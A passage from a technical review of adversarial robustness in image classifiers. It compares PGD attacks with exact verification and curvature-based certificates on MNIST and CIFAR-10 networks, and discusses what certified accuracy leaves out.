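| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1, adversarial | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% | 136 |
| The same, 0.1, certified | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 3.5 |
| The same, 0.3, certified | 77.30% | 74.21% | 74.21% | 5.1 |
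| The same, 0.4, certified | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255, certified | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 8/255, certified | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% | 15 |

For the adversarially trained network in the first row, PGD overestimated accuracy by 0.71 percentage points. Only 5.72% of the test images were correctly classified but vulnerable, so PGD missed an eighth of these. At ε = 0.4 it missed 43% of them.

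PGD almost always succeeded when an image had an adversarial example much closer than ε, but its success rate dropped sharply when the nearest one was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues say this is because PGD then reaches an adversarial example from a smaller share of starting points. They examined PGD with a single random start, so restarts would probably find some of the adversarial examples it missed. They also point out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the threat set.

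The adversarially trained convolutional network at ε = 0.1 took almost 40 times as long to verify as the certified network with the same architecture, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. On average, 546 of the adversarially trained network's 4,804 units were unstable, compared with 121 for the certified network, where the solver settled over 95% of the images without splitting any unit. The certified network for ε = 0.4 had only 173 unstable units, so PGD can fail on many vulnerable images even when the network is easy for an exact solver.

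Carlini and colleagues measured distances instead of accuracies. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class, then used Reluplex to find the true minimum to within 0.001. Their MNIST networks had fewer than 100 hidden units. They tested each network on 90 cases, using ten images with nine target classes each.

With a limit on the largest pixel change, the solver finished 81 cases for an adversarially trained network and 38 for an ordinary one. In both groups, the smallest adversarial change was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack found. For one image of a nine, it was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target class. At ε = 0.1, an attack with a 12% error would miss images whose nearest adversarial example lies between 0.088 and 0.1. This fits the pattern Tjeng and colleagues found for PGD.

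In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the best solution and ended in a worse local minimum. Random steps before the attack didn't help much, but a small step towards the known optimum did. This is direct evidence, from a very small network, that restarts can give similar results and still miss a better one.

The exact distances also made it possible to compare the two networks without relying on any attack. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. But in seven of those cases the minimum distance fell, by 12.8% on average.

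### Proving a bound on curvature

Exact solvers of this kind need piecewise linear networks. For smooth networks, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived a bound on the input Hessian that holds for every possible input. It concerns the correct class's lead over one other class, not the cross-entropy loss, so high confidence can't hide the curvature. For a network with N layers, the Hessian of that lead is

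$$H=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}B_k^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s_k\odot\sigma''(z_k)\big)\,B_k .$$

Here z_k contains the inputs to the units in layer k, and B_k describes how they change with the image. The vector s_k describes how the lead changes with the layer's outputs, and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. Each layer therefore contributes the curvature of its activation function, multiplied twice by the sensitivity of the layers before it and once by the sensitivity of the layers after it.

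To get a bound that doesn't depend on the image, Singla and Feizi replace each part with its largest possible size:

$$\|H\|\ \le\ h\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}r_k^2\,S_k .$$

The number h is the largest absolute value of σ″. The factor r_k bounds the size of B_k. It starts at r₁ = ‖W₁‖, and each further layer multiplies it by the norm of that layer's weight matrix and by the activation's steepest slope. S_k is a similar product of the absolute values of the later weights.

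Such products are valid upper bounds, but they can be far too large when different layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. Each matrix has norm 3, so the bound is 9, but together they multiply both coordinates by 1.5. The bound on r is six times too large, and squaring it makes the curvature bound 36 times too large.

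The next table shows how the problem grows with depth. Singla and Feizi trained fully connected networks with sigmoid activations on MNIST, using perturbations from their own attack. The sampled column gives the largest eigenvalue found over the test images, averaged over pairs of classes. The accuracies are for a Euclidean radius of 0.5. In the last three rows, training also penalised the proved curvature bound.

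| Layers | Penalty weight | Sampled curvature | Proved bound | Accuracy under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 96.17% | 95.04% |
| 3 | 0 | 19 | 3,295 | 90.26% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 343,582 | 83.04% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 96.28% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.70% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 94.65% | 93.41% |

For the four-layer network without the penalty, the true limit on curvature could be anywhere between roughly 87 and 343,582. At radius 0.5, the proved bound gives a bracket almost 86,000 wide. The penalty narrows the bracket to 2.6 and lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. It changed the network as well as the bound, since the sampled curvature also fell and accuracy under attack rose by more than 11 points.

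These results partly answer the objection of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues that a distance penalty large enough to guarantee concavity leaves the adversary almost powerless. The objection is correct for a network with a curvature bound in the hundreds of thousands. But if the attacker minimises the lead plus a penalty proportional to squared distance, the four-layer network trained with the curvature penalty makes that problem provably well behaved for any coefficient above about 5, instead of about 172,000. This may not carry over to large image classifiers. The networks tested are fully connected and classify handwritten digits, and Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow networks of this type do poorly on it.

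Their method sometimes gives the exact answer, for the same reason that a small enough Euclidean ball has only one maximum. To find the lowest lead f within distance ρ of the image x₀, they minimise

$$f(x)+\tfrac\eta2\big(\|x-x_0\|^2-\rho^2\big).$$

If η is at least the proved bound on downward curvature, this function is convex and gradient descent finds its minimum. If that minimum lies at distance exactly ρ, the penalty term is zero there, and no point in the ball has a lower lead. Swapping distance and lead gives a similar problem, whose solution is the nearest adversarial example if it lies exactly on the decision boundary.

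With curvature penalties of 0.03 to 0.07, the first check succeeded for every test image at ρ = 0.5, so the perturbations were provably the worst in the ball. The second check succeeded for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of images on networks with two, three and four layers. Without the penalty, the first check succeeded for 5.05% of images on the two-layer network and for none on the deeper ones.

Low curvature makes the exact solution possible, and smoothness alone isn't enough. Singla and Feizi contrast the exact solution with the hardness of verifying ReLU networks and see it as support for smooth activations. However, their unpenalised networks were also smooth, and their curvature bound was too large. The smooth function log(1 + exp(βx))/β approaches a ReLU as β grows, so smooth networks can encode nearly the same logic puzzles as ReLU networks.

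Their certified accuracies also don't cover every wrong class, as a complete certificate must. Unless they state otherwise, they check only the wrong class with the highest logit, and a smaller perturbation could in principle reach a different one. The effect is probably small, because their average certified distances were larger for random and least likely classes.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, do cover every class, and their method also handles convolutional and residual networks. Given a curvature bound L for the lead m over one wrong class, they certify the radius

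$$r=\frac{\sqrt{\|\nabla m\|^2+2Lm}-\|\nabla m\|}{L}$$

and take the smallest value over the wrong classes. This is the formula that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for the smallest fooling perturbation, but with a proved L it is a guarantee. For a lead of 2 and a gradient of length 1, the certified radius is 1 if L = 2 and 0.06 if L = 1,000.

A simpler certificate uses only a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how steep the lead can be anywhere. The lead then can't vanish within a distance of m/K. If K = 4 in the same example, this distance is 0.5, and the curvature certificate is better only when L is below 12, so curvature information doesn't always help. Both certificates improve if the bound compares other inputs only with the image being certified, and not with each other. Entesari and colleagues call the resulting constants anchored, and on MNIST networks they were much smaller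 than the global ones.

They also use the lower half of the bracket to prove that an attack must succeed. A step of length r against the lead's gradient lowers the lead by at least r‖∇m‖ − Lr²/2. If this exceeds the lead, an adversarial example must exist, which proves the network can be fooled without a search. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% ordinary accuracy, the method proved this for 645 of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.14. PGD fooled the network on 773 of the images it had classified correctly, so the proof covered most of the successful attacks.

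### What the undecided images mean

On that network, accuracy was 48.46% under PGD, and Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of images as robust. The difference is the 1.30% of images for which PGD found no adversarial example but certification did not prove that none exists. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.16% and 48.46%, inclusive.

The undecided share depends on the verifier as well as the network. The first three rows of the next table use the same MNIST network and threat set, and differ only in the software that solved the integer program.

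| Network and method | Accuracy under attack or search | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, Gurobi | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0.00% |
| Small convolutional, Cbc | 95.70% | 95.18% | 0.52% |
| Small convolutional, GLPK | 96.50% | 92.70% | 3.80% |
| One hidden layer, original weights | 85.64% | 69.19% | 16.45% |
| One hidden layer, small weights removed | 84.97% | 81.74% | 3.23% |
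| Four layers, PGD training, curvature certificate | 96.26% | 0.00% | 96.26% |
| Four layers, curvature penalty, same certificate | 94.65% | 93.41% | 1.24% |

For the fifth row, Tjeng and colleagues zeroed the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second, and rescaled the rest. The network's ordinary error rate rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but certified accuracy rose by more than 12 points. Most of that increase must come from easier verification, because the solver found slightly more adversarial examples.

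The sixth row is the most extreme, with a certified accuracy of zero, but the defence is not necessarily worthless. For the same network, Singla and Feizi's curvature method certified an average distance of 0.0066, while CROWN, a verifier that encloses each activation between straight lines, certified an average of 0.254. Both are valid lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so the smaller one is due more to the looseness of the method than to the network. On the network in the last row, the curvature method certified 1.06 and CROWN only 0.40. A certificate tends to work best on networks trained to suit it. On small networks without such training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified distance for the usual box was less than half the true minimum.

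Certified accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to rank adversarial training against certified training. The two convolutional MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 had nearly the same accuracy under PGD, but the solver proved almost three points more for the one trained with certified training. That network's true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%, and the adversarially trained network's is between 92.79% and 95.79%, so either could be the more robust.

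The undecided images also may not resemble the decided ones. Both the attack and the proof failed on them, so many of them probably lie near the limit of what the network can withstand. Someone who has to act on the result can rely on the certified figure, since it is the only one that can't overstate the network's robustness.

Networks with formal guarantees can be much less accurate. The certified ResNet for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 classified only 27.07% of unaltered images correctly, and the solver proved 22.40% robust. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 44.04% under AutoAttack for the same threat set. These are early examples of both methods, with different architectures. Still, the second network's true robust accuracy would be below 22.40% only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for more than a fifth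 of all test images. That is about twice PGD's largest shortfall in the exact comparisons above, and AutoAttack is a much stronger test than PGD from one random start.

### What a guarantee leaves out

A certificate covers one threat set, and robustness can fall quickly outside it. One convolutional CIFAR-10 network of Entesari and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49.53% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, 33.36% at 72/255 and 16.95% at 108/255. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable units in a certified MNIST network trained at ε = 0.1 rose sharply as soon as ε exceeded 0.102. Training had apparently made the network easy to verify only up to about the ε used in training.

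Changing the norm can make a guarantee much smaller. The largest box that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 36/255 in 3,072 dimensions allows each pixel to change by only 0.65/255, less than a tenth of the usual 8/255. Neither shape covers small rotations, which change many pixel values by large amounts. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues can handle other changes, such as some kinds of blurring, if the allowed images form a union of shapes with flat faces. Somebody has to define that set first, and Tjeng and colleagues describe choosing perturbations that people would regard as harmless as an open research problem. The distributional certificate of Sinha and colleagues bounds an average loss under a shared budget, so it doesn't guarantee the prediction for any single image.

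Network size also limits verification. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units and was trained for certification. To work around this limit, Carlini and colleagues suggest applying a defence to a small network, verifying that network and taking the result as evidence about the defence in general. They argue that a defence that fails on a large data set will probably fail on a small one too. That is plausible but not always true, since TRADES with the same settings produced masked gradients much more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

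Randomised smoothing scales to large networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and a probability close to 1 can require very many noisy copies of each image.

Most proofs also treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts the two large numbers before adding the 1. A tiny positive lead in the proof may therefore be negative on a particular machine. The solver rounds as well, so a certificate with almost no margin deserves some suspicion.

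A similar problem affects the curvature bounds. Singla and Feizi estimate the spectral norm of each weight matrix with 25 steps of power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. The product of these estimates is a proven upper bound only if the iteration has converged. The iteration usually comes close, but a strict proof would need an upper bound on each norm, such as the Frobenius norm, which is looser.

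Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test images. For a new, unlabelled image, a certificate can show that the prediction stays the same throughout the threat set, but not that it is correct.
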